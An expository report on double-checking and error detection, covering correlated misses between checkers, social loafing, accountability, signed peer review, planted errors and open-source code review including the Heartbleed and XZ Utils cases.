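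Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved that this happens whenever some faults are harder to find than others. For any particular error, let *θ* be the chance that a checker misses it. Two people who work separately both miss it with probability *θ*². The share of all errors that both miss is therefore the average of *θ*², and the average of a set of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance:

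share both miss = (average *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

In the example, the average is 0.3 and the variance is 0.12, which gives 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.21. The variance can't be negative, so the simple formula overstates the benefit of repeating the same check unless every error is equally hard to find.

The result also suggests giving the second checker a different method. How much this helps depends on whether the errors that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. Suppose the second checker ignores the machine's answer and works from the source documents, which is slow and catches only 60% of errors, but catches plausible and ordinary ones equally often. This person catches fewer errors than the first checker, yet the pair finds 88 of the 100 errors, compared with 79 for two people who both use the first checker's method. According to Littlewood and colleagues, two methods can find even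 more errors than they would if their failures were independent, provided each is strong where the other is weak.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. Even if two of the least experienced readers erred independently after a wrong suggestion, the chance that at least one was right would be only about 36%. The experiment shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can sway people, but not how often this would happen in a clinic, because the researchers had made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong.

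Shared misses also occur without any machine advice. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* reports a trial in Oslo in which radiologists independently read ordinary mammograms and three-dimensional images of 24,301 women. Screening found cancer in 230 of the women. One reading of the ordinary mammograms caught 146 of these cancers and the other caught 152. If the misses had been independent, both readings would have missed about 28 cancers. They both missed 55, which were found only on the three-dimensional images.

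Loafing doesn't readily explain the extra 27, because any general slackening would already have lowered the totals of 146 and 152, which the calculation takes as given. The real overlap was probably larger, because the 230 excludes cancers that every reading missed.

### Loafing and shared blind spots together

Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents have long put this kind of overlap into their calculations. As Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, explain, the usual method starts from the chance *m* that a person fails at a task. If someone has already failed at the task before it, the chance rises to

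*a* + (1 − *a*)*m*

where *a* is the degree of dependence. Analysts choose between five levels: zero, low (1/20), moderate (1/7), high (1/2) and complete (1). For the two readings of ordinary mammograms in Oslo, *a* works out at about 0.48, close to the "high" level.

At the high level, much less loafing cancels the gain. The critical loss drops from 44% to 26% if a lone checker finds 40% of errors, from 35% to 17% if a lone checker finds 70%, and from 24% to 8% if a lone checker finds 90%. If two people who would each find 70% alone both lost 25% of that rate to loafing, together they would find only 65% of errors, fewer than one of them would find alone.

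These figures are a more reliable guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. The five levels never had a documented basis, and engineers have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park's first attempt to measure *a*, with students running a simulated reactor, gave values from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. But each value is based on only one or two students, out of 12 to 16, who failed at both actions, and the same person performed both actions in a pair.

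The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance is more useful on what to look for. It says that dependence between people comes mainly from a shared mindset, and that they are likely to repeat an error if they base their diagnosis on the same plant indications. A second checker is unlikely to be independent if they stand at the operator's shoulder, know and trust the operator, and have no form to fill in. New information from any source can break the mindset. Two people who both start from an automated diagnosis share an indication, which could explain why the cockpit crews who relied on an automated aid did no better than students working alone.

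Two AI systems can have the same problem without any loafing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when one model reviews code written by another from the same family, with no separate specification to check it against, the two together miss nearly as much as either would alone.

A researcher can't tell loafing from shared blind spots by the team's score alone. Loafing makes each person find fewer errors than they would when working alone. Shared blind spots don't change how many errors each person finds, but they make the two checkers miss more of the same ones. The drop in individual detection in the 2018 Berlin experiments therefore points to loafing. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes auditing doctors and language models by comparing their errors on the same cases, and reports that current standards for clinical AI studies don't seem to require this.

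### False alarms and working time

A second checker also adds false alarms. If each person wrongly reports 5% of correct items and someone has to follow up every report, the pair wrongly reports up to 9.75%. The teams in the blinded image experiment raised only 1.4 more false alarms per session than lone inspectors while finding about 11 more targets. That was a good tradeoff, but it would be less favorable if each false alarm led to a biopsy or a plant shutdown.

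A further check can remove many false alarms. In Oslo, at least one of four readings flagged 3,794 women, and a consensus decision dismissed the flags for three-quarters of them. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites evidence that a third reader who settles disagreements reduces recalls with little reduction in the number of cancers detected. But the extra check takes more of the radiologists' time.

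Adding a second checker roughly doubles the working time, even without a third person. Teams in the blinded image experiment spent 15.3 seconds on each image, compared with 8.0 for lone inspectors. Over 320 images, lone inspectors spent about three minutes for each target they found, and the second inspection took about three and a half minutes for each extra target. The second inspection was nearly as productive as the first because the first missed so many targets.

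A second checker adds much less when the first is good. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain ten errors. A person who finds 90% of them catches nine, and an equally careful colleague who rereads all 1,000 catches 0.9 more on average. If loafing cut each person's detection rate by a quarter and they missed errors independently, together they would catch 8.9 errors in 2,000 readings, slightly fewer than one careful person working alone would catch in 1,000. This is consistent with the image-inspection paper, which recommends double checks mainly where individuals perform far below the desired level, misses matter much more than false alarms, and the checkers have no competing tasks.

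None of these comparisons shows that two people do better than one person given twice as much time. A lone inspector who spent 15 seconds on each image might also have found many more targets, but the experiments did not test this. A second person has the advantage of not having already looked at the image, while a person working alone has nobody to leave the work to.

Software can also save time by doing some of the reading. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises a randomised Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, in which AI-supported screening cut the reading workload by 44.3% compared with standard double reading by two radiologists without AI. AI-supported screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with standard double reading, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

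## Does making each checker identifiable restore effort?

Putting a name on each person's work restores effort mainly when somebody can also judge how good the work is. This is easy when people shout or list ideas, but harder when they check output. A supervisor may know who read a batch of 500 documents and that the reader reported three errors, but not whether the batch contained three errors or ten. This may be why identifying people has large effects in loafing experiments, while signatures on real reviews have changed little.

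### A name needs a standard

In 1981 Williams, Harkins and Latané found that people loafed less when the experimenters could clearly tell who had produced what. This suggested that anonymity caused loafing and that identifying each person would prevent it, but evaluating someone's work takes more than knowing who did it.

Seitchik and Harkins (2014), in *The Effects of Nonconscious and Conscious Goals on Performance*, define evaluation as comparing a measure of a person's output with a standard, which may be other people's results, a perfect score, or the person's own earlier results. In a typical loafing experiment, the experimenter has a standard but can't see anyone's individual output. Participants may know that they detected 12 signals, for example, but not whether 12 is good.

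Harkins, White and Utman separated these two ingredients in a 2000 experiment, which Seitchik and Harkins summarise. People had ten minutes to list uses for a knife. Some believed the experimenter could evaluate their individual lists, and others believed this was impossible. The experimenters asked some people only to do their best. They also told the rest that people in earlier research had listed 40 uses, and urged half of that group to reach 40 themselves. The table gives the average number of uses listed.

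| | Asked to do their best | Knew that others had managed 40 | Urged to reach 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter can evaluate | 31.3 | 32.9 | 39.3 |
| Experimenter can't evaluate | 19.3 | 30.2 | 32.1 |

When people had no standard to compare themselves with, those who couldn't be evaluated listed 12 fewer uses than those who could. Learning how others had done restored 11 of those 12, although the experimenter still couldn't see who had written what. Harkins and his colleagues think people wanted to find out how well they could do, and worked hard enough to satisfy themselves.

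Only people who expected evaluation and were asked to reach 40 came close to it. When the experimenter mentioned the figure just for interest, people who expected evaluation did no better than those who had never heard it. People who expect evaluation seem to do what the evaluator asks for and little more. If a supervisor asks checkers for 40 pages an hour, identifying them may lead them to meet that target rather than read carefully.

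Loafing can also disappear when a group has a standard for judging its joint output, as Harkins and Szymanski found in two experiments published in 1989. One experiment used a maximising task, where more is better, and the other an optimising task, where people try to get as close as possible to a correct result. A manager could tell a pair of checkers how many errors they had missed between them, without recording who missed which.

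This may work less well for a double check, because a good joint score can hide an idle member. If one person finds 90% of the errors and the other reads nothing, the pair still scores 90%. Naming each checker wouldn't solve the whole problem either, since effort fell with group size in Kerr and Bruun's experiment even though every member was identifiable.

### Accountable pilots

An accountable person is identifiable and also expects to have to explain or justify what they did. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether accountability would make pilots check automation more carefully. Pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have computer displays in place of most dials, flew simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors. Varying how accountable the pilots were made no significant difference to their performance.

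The researchers then compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it against other cues and less likely to make errors.

This second finding is a correlation, because the experimenters could not assign the feeling of accountability at random. It therefore does not show that making pilots feel more accountable would have made them check more. A conscientious pilot may check more and also feel more accountable, without one causing the other. Checking may also produce the feeling, because a pilot who has compared every instruction with the instruments has good reason to say they took responsibility.

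Some of these pilots had phantom memories of cues, so their reports of how they felt deserve some caution too. The comparison was also post hoc, meaning the researchers hadn't planned it as their main test. With many possible comparisons, a few will look significant by chance.

### Accountable for what?

The effect may depend on what people have to answer for. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes a flight simulation that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000. People who were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions verified the automation more and showed less automation bias. The pilots may have responded differently because they already answer to employers and regulators for their flying, so an experimenter's demand added little.

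*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* also reports a benefit. Fifty-two students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students. The result is encouraging but ambiguous, because accountability may have improved performance with the less reliable aid or worsened it with the more reliable one.

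Kupfer and colleagues ran an experiment in which 93 people, most of them students, played recruiters. For each of two jobs, they picked five of ten applicants with the help of a dashboard that rated everyone's suitability. The dashboard overrated two applicants for each job and underrated one, and participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

One group read basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors, so it was essential to check all the relevant information. A third group instead read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons afterwards. The page counts and choices below are for the first job.

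| Instructions | "I checked because I felt responsible" (1 to 5) | Detail pages opened | Suitable applicants chosen (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2.64 | 8.3 | 4.10 |
| Warning about errors | 2.70 | 15.2 | 4.39 |
| Notice of responsibility | 3.50 | 10.5 | 4.16 |

People who read the notice were more likely to say that responsibility had made them check, but they did not check significantly more than the group with basic instructions. The warning about errors increased checking on some measures. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the notice.

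Both texts told people to verify, so the difference probably comes from the reasons they gave. The notice explained who would be responsible for a mistake, while the warning suggested that checking would find errors. In terms of the Collective Effort Model, the warning strengthened the link between a person's effort and their own performance.

However, knowing that a machine can err is not always enough. In the experiment described in *Automation* that compared students with and without an automated aid, students thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions.

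Kupfer and colleagues suggest that their notice may have failed because it stressed responsibility for the decision. They cite earlier research in which people did better when they were responsible for how they made a decision, but not when they were responsible for its outcome.

In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand randomly assigned forecasters, however, those held accountable for getting the answer right were more accurate than those held accountable for reasoning well, and the gap grew over time. Forecasters eventually learn what happened, so their forecasts can be judged against it, but checkers rarely learn which errors they missed. Until they do, holding them accountable for results may do little more than warn them that they will be blamed if something goes wrong.

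### Signed peer reviews

Medical journals have run randomised trials of signed reviews with working experts. In 1998, Godlee and her colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted and altered it to contain eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 reviewers, asked some to sign their reports and others not to, and hid the authors' names from about half of those reviewers. They received 221 reports.

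The average reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Among reviewers who didn't know who the authors were, those who signed found 1.7 on average and those who didn't sign found 2.1. Among reviewers who did know, the averages were 1.8 and 1.9. None of these differences was significant. In the knife experiment, people whose work the experimenter could evaluate produced about 60% more than people whose work couldn't be evaluated. With a gain that large, the signers would have found about three weaknesses each.

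van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*, tested signatures on 125 papers that authors had submitted to the *BMJ*. Each paper went to two reviewers, and the researchers picked one at random to have their name revealed to the authors. Two editors, who didn't know which reviewer was which, rated each review from 1 to 5. Identified reviewers averaged 3.09 and anonymous ones 3.06. The 95% confidence interval excludes a difference of 0.4 points, the smallest that the researchers had decided would matter to an editor. The two groups also spent similar amounts of time.

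Being identified most clearly affected people's willingness to take part. Among those first invited, 35% of those who had to be identified declined, compared with 23% of those who could stay anonymous. An employer can order staff to sign, but a journal that relies on volunteers may lose some of its checkers.

Other trials were slightly more favourable to signing. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of research on open publishing, describes a trial at a psychiatry journal in which signed reviews were significantly better, averaging 3.35 out of 5 against 3.14 for unsigned ones. Reviewers who signed also reported spending longer on each paper, about two hours compared with an hour and 40 minutes for those who did not sign.

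That trial also shows why comparing people who choose to sign with people who don't is misleading. Reviewers who had refused to take part wrote reviews that averaged 2.78, which was 0.57 points below the signed reviews. A journal that made this comparison might have attributed the whole gap to the signature. When reviewers were randomly assigned to sign or not, the gap was 0.21 points.

An earlier trial by van Rooyen and her colleagues comes closer to a double check, because it revealed some reviewers' names to the other person reviewing the same paper. Their reviews scored 2.96, compared with 2.82 for reviewers whose names stayed hidden, a difference the researchers considered too small to matter to an editor. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) tested a larger audience by telling some reviewers that their signed reviews might appear on the journal's website. These reviewers took about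 25 minutes longer, but their reviews were no better, and many of those invited refused to take part.

Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, combined the trials and found that identifying reviewers improved the quality of reviews by 0.14 of a standard deviation. If quality follows a bell curve, the average identified reviewer would do better than about 56% of anonymous ones. Their combined figures show no significant change in the time spent on reviews, although they write in their discussion that identified reviewers spent longer.

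Even this small gain may not mean that reviewers catch more errors. The editors' scale rates things like whether comments are constructive and backed by examples, but van Rooyen and colleagues point out that it can't show whether the comments are correct. The measure closest to catching errors is Godlee's count of the planted weaknesses that reviewers found, and signing made no detectable difference to it. Bruce and colleagues' quality estimate leaves out this count because they used Godlee's trial only in their analysis of rejections.

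These trials don't show that anonymous checkers work as hard as identified ones, though, because the editor knew who every reviewer was. Signing only revealed the reviewer's name to the authors, the other reviewer or the public as well. It also gave these people no standard to judge the review against, so an author who reads a signed review may not know what the reviewer missed.

### Gentler verdicts

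Identified reviewers also recommended rejection less often. Bruce and colleagues estimate that identification multiplied the odds of a rejection by 0.56. If a third of anonymous reviewers would reject a paper, about 22% of identified ones would. The effect varied considerably between trials, so the exact figure is uncertain.

The identified reviewers may have set a higher bar for rejection to avoid offending someone who would know their name, or the anonymous reviewers may have been too harsh. The trials can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knew which papers deserved rejection.

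The engineer who installed a language model might resent a bad review of its output, and so might a manager who wants the output released by Friday. Whether a checker leans toward approving or reporting doubtful items could therefore depend on who sees the checker's name. If only people who want the output approved see it, identifying checkers may discourage them from reporting doubtful items. If the only consequence of being identified is blame for missed errors, checkers have a reason to report every doubtful item and leave someone else to sort them out.

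### What a signature can do

When several people share a check, signing it mainly ties the group's outcome more closely to the signer's own. If an error gets through and causes harm, the signer can be held personally responsible. But this happens only after several other things have gone wrong.

Suppose that one document in 100 contains an error, that a partner catches 70% of errors, and that half of the errors the partner misses are discovered later. Someone who signs a document without reading it then has about a 1 in 670 chance of having to explain a missed error. A busy person who trusts their partner may well accept that risk. The Wyoming lawyers who signed motions they hadn't checked took a much larger risk, apparently without realising it.

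A signature is also quick to give, so people can come to sign out of habit without checking. A more specific statement may help. A lawyer who has to write "I looked up each of these 27 cases and read the cited page" can't as easily assume that a colleague did it. The lawyers in Lacey v. State Farm did check every citation once one of them had to vouch personally for the result, but they were already in trouble by then.

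### Logging each check

A log of individual checks lets a supervisor see on the same day that someone left a quarter of the readings unopened, so checkers' effort has direct consequences for them even when no error has caused harm.

The Berlin experiments only partly support the idea that making each checker identifiable restores effort. The software recorded every operator's clicks, including those of operators who loafed, so recording alone evidently didn't restore effort. Checking recovered when people expected feedback on their individual performance. A log may therefore have no effect if nobody reads it or if checkers don't expect anyone to.

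Clicks are also an imperfect measure of checking. In *Check the box!*, people who opened more detail pages chose more suitable applicants, with a correlation of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second, so differences in opened pages accounted for about 24% and 12% of the variation in people's choices. The group that read the warning opened nearly twice as many detail pages for the first job as the group with basic instructions, but did not choose significantly better. Everyone did well on this task, which left little room for improvement.

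Those correlations come from people who had nothing to gain by clicking. If an employer starts to reward opened pages, some checkers will open them without reading, which will make the log less informative. Others may look at a page without taking in what it says, an effect that *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports from earlier research.

### Planting errors

Planted errors provide a standard that is usually missing for measuring each checker's performance. Someone puts a known number of wrong outputs among the real ones, records who finds them, and tells people which ones they missed. This also gives people more to find, so their performance depends more on effort than it does when a reliable machine leaves few errors to catch.

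The person in an earlier example checks 60 documents a day and meets a real error about once every 40 working days. If one document in 100 contains a planted error, they will meet one roughly every other day. Skipping a document then carries a one in 100 chance of missing something the employer is certain to notice, compared with one in 670 for the signature.

Kupfer and colleagues recommend building deliberate errors into decision-support systems and pointing out the ones that people overlook. Their experiment didn't test this, but they cite studies in which people who had seen a system fail during training checked its output more afterwards. The trainees at Fort Bliss also detected more signals when a visiting sergeant or officer pointed out the ones they had missed.

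Feedback alone has a poorer record. In Bruce and colleagues' analysis, training, mentoring and sending reviewers the editor's rating of their work did not, taken together, improve reviews. A rating may be too vague to help, since a score of 3 out of 5, unlike a planted error, doesn't show reviewers what they missed.

The scores take a long time to become reliable. At 0.6 planted errors a day, a checker needs about four months to meet 50. Someone who really finds 70% of errors will usually score between 57% and 83% on those 50, so a manager who reacts to each month's figures will often be responding to chance. The score also has to count false alarms, because a person who flags every document will catch every planted error.

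Checkers may learn to recognise the planted errors, especially if the same person or program invents them all. They would then look for the kinds of mistake the employer plants instead of the kinds the machine makes. Someone must also remove any missed planted errors before the documents are used.

Individual scores may also make colleagues less willing to help each other. In the forecasting tournament, people accountable for their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively than people accountable for accuracy. People accountable for both were more accurate than those judged only on reasoning, and shared knowledge more effectively than those judged only on accuracy.

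An employer might avoid some of the defensiveness by privately showing people their own scores next to the typical score for the job. In the knife experiment, a standard that only the workers could use recovered nearly all the lost effort. But that task lasted ten minutes, and people may lose interest in a private score after a few weeks of routine checking.

### Giving each checker a separate portion

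Dividing the work makes each person's check necessary, whereas the remedies so far leave it redundant. Nobody else will catch an error in a person's own share, so the group's performance depends more on each individual's. In Harkins and Petty's television experiment, people who each had a quadrant of the screen to themselves made few errors even when they were anonymous.

Peer review offers some indirect support. Bruce and colleagues found that adding a reviewer assigned to check the statistics improved the quality of the final paper by 0.58 standard deviations. The estimate comes from two trials at one journal, covering 105 papers in total. The added reviewer also brought expertise and increased the number of people reading each paper, so the gain doesn't show that anyone tried harder.

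When checkers divide the work, each item is checked only once. If each person would find 70% of errors alone, a team that splits a batch finds 70%. A pair who both check the whole batch finds 77%, even if loafing cuts each person's detection rate by a quarter, provided they miss errors independently. If each would find 90% alone, the split finds 90% and the loafing pair 89%. Splitting therefore does more harm to error detection when individual checks are poor, although it takes half the time in both cases.

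A compromise is to give each person a separate portion but also send a sample of the documents to both, without telling them which ones are shared. The checkers then can't put less effort into the shared documents. The sample also makes it possible to estimate each checker's detection rate without planting errors. If one checker finds 18 errors in the sample and the other finds 15 of those 18, the second checker's estimated detection rate is about 83%. This estimate will be too high if some errors look right to both checkers, because errors that neither reports aren't counted.

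## Do many reviewers make software safer?

More reviewers can make software safer, but only if some of them read the code closely, recognise a flaw and tell someone who will fix it. Allowing more people to read the code improves safety much less. Most of the evidence comes from open-source software, whose source code anyone may read. A popular program can have thousands of potential reviewers, and usually nobody has told them which parts to check.

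The programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known case for having many reviewers in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," he wrote. He called this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel. In Raymond's fuller version, a large enough group of testers and developers will quickly pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. Torvalds added that one person often finds a problem and another understands it, and that finding it is harder.

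Raymond's contributors differ from two inspectors who search the same circuit boards. They volunteer because they use the software and care enough to study it. Each new user stresses the program in a different way and brings different tools, so they seldom repeat each other's work. Under the Collective Effort Model, they also have little reason to loaf, because someone who reports a crash gets a better program, and in the early days of Linux might get it the next day.

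Raymond argued that if his law were false, a system as complex as Linux, with so many people changing it, should have collapsed under its bugs. But his argument applies only to bugs that cause problems for users. A security flaw may cause none until someone exploits it, so thousands of people can use the program every day and have nothing to report.

### From being able to look to getting a fix

Publishing source code guarantees only that many people can look at it. For them to catch a security flaw, some of them have to read the code, be able to recognize the flaw, and report it to someone who will act.

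Suppose 1,000 programmers could read a piece of code. Each has a one in 1,000 chance of reading it closely, and anyone who does has a 30% chance of spotting a particular flaw. If they act independently and always report what they find, the chance that at least one of them catches the flaw is 1 − (1 − 0.0003)^1000, or about 26%. Two equally skilled people who were certain to read the code closely would have a 51% chance of catching it.

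### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that many websites and devices use to encrypt their traffic. One computer could send another a short "heartbeat" message, and the other would send it back to show that the connection was still working. The code didn't check that the message was as long as the sender said, so an attacker could overstate the length and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever else was in the other computer's memory, which might include passwords. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that the flaw exposed 24–55% of popular websites that used encryption.

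Anyone could have read the faulty code, but few people seem to have. OpenSSL had two main developers and received about $2,000 a year in donations. The Register (2014) suggested that perhaps only two people had studied the code before other software makers adopted it. They were Seggelmann, who wrote it, and Stephen Henson, the OpenSSL developer who added it to the project. Seggelmann said the developer who reviewed his code had also failed to notice the missing check.

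Steve Marquess, who raised money for OpenSSL, described a larger audience for its code in an essay reproduced by Zeus News. He wrote that security researchers had studied OpenSSL in detail over the years and published papers about its flaws, and that finding this one would have made any of them look good. Large companies and government agencies also relied on the library. Yet the flaw remained for two years. The two accounts are compatible, since researchers can study a library closely without reading every new addition to it.

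Marquess complained that rich companies used OpenSSL and contributed nothing. They faced something like the volunteer's dilemma, because any one of them could have paid for a thorough check to protect them all. Inside the project, overwork explains the failure at least as well as loafing does. Marquess said the developers were turning away paid work because they had no time for it, and nothing suggests that the reviewer tried less hard because he expected someone else to look.

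According to ADTmag's *Learning from Heartbleed* (2014), Neel Mehta of Google's security team and engineers at Codenomicon, a company that makes software-testing tools, reported the flaw. Marquess says Codenomicon found it shortly after Google. OpenSSL fixed it quickly once it was reported. Since some people were able to see the flaw, the main weakness was that too few capable people had looked at those lines.

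OpenSSL's history after Heartbleed supports this. Donors paid for full-time developers, and the team grew to 15 members by the end of 2014. From 2014 to 2016, people reported 91 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, compared with 64 in all the years before. Only five of the 91 were in code written after Heartbleed, so the other 86 had gone unnoticed in older code.

Automated testing also contributed to these discoveries. Sixteen OpenSSL vulnerability reports specify the technique used to find the flaw, and in every case it was fuzz testing, in which a program automatically feeds the software huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs. The project also simplified its code, wrote more tests and, from July 2014, required a core member to approve every change. In 2017 it raised the requirement to two approvals. Walden's before-and-after comparison can't show how much any one of these measures helped.

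### The XZ Utils backdoor

Heartbleed was an accident, but ten years later someone deliberately put a backdoor (a hidden way into other people's computers) in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include.

Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby and told its mailing list that his resources were too limited. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how an attacker exploited this. From October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent Collin useful changes. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed him to hand over the project. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

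XZ Utils now had two maintainers instead of one, which would look like an improvement to anyone counting reviewers. In February 2024, Jia Tan hid attack code in the project and released a new version containing it. On some Linux systems, the code would have let the attacker run commands through the remote-login program without logging in.

Reading the public code would not have revealed the whole backdoor. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that part of it was only in the release archives, the packaged copies that Linux distributors download. Collin (as Larhzu, 2024), in *xz backdoor*, confirmed that Jia Tan created and signed those archives and that the code that triggered the attack was never in the public repository. The rest was in binary test files, which can't be read like ordinary source code. Such files are common in compression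 software, and reviewers seldom look at them closely.

Andres Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, discovered the backdoor because remote logins on his test systems were using too much processor time. With the new version of XZ Utils, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. He first suspected that someone had tampered with one distributor's package, but traced the problem to XZ Utils itself. He published his findings on 29 March, five weeks after the release and before most Linux distributions had adopted it.

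Raymond's theory explains this discovery quite well. Freund was a user with unusual tools, doing something the attacker hadn't expected, and he could investigate because most of the code was open. But he noticed the backdoor because it was slow, not because he read the malicious code, and a faster one might have spread much further.

The case also shows why it matters who receives a report. Red Hat's Linux distributions had begun to show Valgrind errors in early March. Jia Tan, an XZ maintainer, published a false explanation and then altered the backdoor to stop the errors. Freund wrote to Linux distributors instead of the XZ project because he suspected someone in the project was involved.

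Heartbleed and XZ show how a crowd can fail, but as with the invented citations, known failures don't give a failure rate.

### More developers, more vulnerabilities?

Researchers have tested whether large numbers of people help in general by comparing files that many people worked on with files that few did. Meneely and Williams (2009) did this for the Linux kernel, asking whether a project can have "too many cooks in the kitchen". *Strengthening the empirical analysis* (2010) continued the work. The results below come from Meneely's 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, which also covers the programming language PHP and Wireshark, a network traffic analyser.

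| | Linux kernel | PHP | Wireshark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 557 | 84 | 19 |
| Files studied | 10,454 | 776 | 2,541 |
| Files with a known vulnerability after release | 284 | 44 | 67 |
| Average developers per vulnerable file | 5.0 | 6 | 6 |
| Average developers per other file | 2.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average changes per vulnerable file | 14.2 | 18 | 13 |
| Average changes per other file | 4.0 | 2 | 4 |

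In all three projects, more people had worked on the vulnerable files than on the other files. Of the Linux files that nine or more developers had changed, 44.4% were vulnerable, compared with under 3% of the rest. But such files were rare and made up only 9.5% of the vulnerable files.

Meneely's count included only people who had changed a file. It left out anyone who studied the file without changing it, however useful their reading was. His results therefore concern the number of people writing code more than the number checking it, and they contradict Raymond less directly than they seem to.

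The vulnerable files had also changed much more often, and every change can introduce a flaw. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of making a file vulnerable, whoever makes it. A file that two people have changed four times has about a 4% chance of being vulnerable, and a file that ten people have changed 40 times has about a 33% chance. The ten-person file is about eight times as likely to be vulnerable, even though the number of people has no effect on the risk.

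Important files can also mislead because code that handles passwords or data from the internet attracts both more developers and more people hunting for vulnerabilities. Meneely could count only known vulnerabilities, so he recorded a neglected file with an undiscovered flaw as having no vulnerabilities. He counted developers before a release and vulnerabilities after it, so the people who fixed the flaws didn't inflate the number of developers. The other problems remain, because a file that was busy before a release will probably attract attention afterwards too.

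OpenSSL shows that counts of developers and vulnerabilities can be badly misleading. Only 51 people contributed changes in the 16 years or so before Heartbleed, but 554 did in the six years after it. Known vulnerabilities rose from four a year to about 30 a year from 2014 to 2016. However, 86 of the 91 vulnerabilities were in code from before Heartbleed, so the new developers had not introduced most of them.

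Comparing the number of reviewers could run into a similar problem. Przymus and Rykaczewski (2026) found that the changes that introduced vulnerabilities into the Linux kernel were typically broader and more complex than the changes that fixed them. If maintainers ask more people to review broad, complex changes, the records will show more flaws in changes with more reviewers, even if each reviewer catches some.

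Meneely found that files were more likely to be vulnerable when separate groups of developers, who otherwise had little work in common, had all changed them. He suggests that such groups should work together more, which is plausible because each group may understand only its own part of the file. But a file that several groups need is probably also central and complicated, which could itself explain the vulnerabilities.

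Extra reviewers also help less if they all look for the same things. *A Security Perspective on Code Review* examined 114 cases in which reviewers of the Chromium browser project had registered a security issue and 71 in which they had missed one. About 1% of the reviewers' comments dealt with security. Some reviewers may have looked for security flaws and found nothing to report, so this figure doesn't measure how much attention they paid to security. But if most reviewers concentrate on whether code works and is easy to maintain, a third or fourth reviewer may add little protection against an attack. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) point out in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* that many open-source projects require a review of every change but still release vulnerable software.

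### Meta names a reviewer

A randomised experiment can separate the effect of the number of reviewers from the effect of how risky the code is. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports three such experiments at Meta, which runs Facebook. One tested whether naming a person stops reviewers from leaving the work to each other.

A programmer at Meta can ask a particular colleague to review a change or send the request to a whole team. One person's approval is enough for the change to move on to further testing. Rigby and colleagues suspected that when a request went only to a team, each member thought someone else would probably deal with it.

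In spring 2023, researchers randomly divided about 12,500 programmers into two groups. When someone in the first group sent a review request only to a team, the software also assigned it to one person, picked at random from the three reviewers it ranked as most suitable. In the second group, such requests still went only to the team.

Naming a person as the reviewer cut the time a change spent in review, including the wait for a reviewer, by 11.6%. The time that reviewers spent looking at each change did not differ significantly (*p* = .37). Changes that already had a named reviewer took no longer than before, although one programmer worried that the named reviewers would neglect other requests.

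The researchers measured speed, not how many defects reviewers found or how many faults later appeared in Meta's products. The similar viewing times suggest that the named reviewers didn't approve changes without reading them. But time is an imperfect measure of attention, as the robot experiment with circuit boards showed.

The other two experiments help to explain the gain in speed. Better matching of reviewers to changes was probably not responsible, because in a 2022 experiment on 82,000 changes, a new recommendation system improved the matching without making reviews significantly faster. The actual reviewer was among the top three suggestions 73% of the time, up from 59%. In the other experiment, with 28,000 programmers, the software favoured less busy reviewers. That didn't speed up reviews either, partly because programmers often ignored a suggestion if the person lacked expertise.

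Giving one person the job therefore seems to matter more than improving the list of candidates. It may work because that person feels responsible, or because a request addressed to them is harder to overlook than one addressed to their team. Meta can get faster reviews without knowing which explanation is right, but an organisation that wants two thorough checks needs to know, because a personal request could get both reviewers to start without making either read more carefully.

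### Who reviews code written by AI agents?

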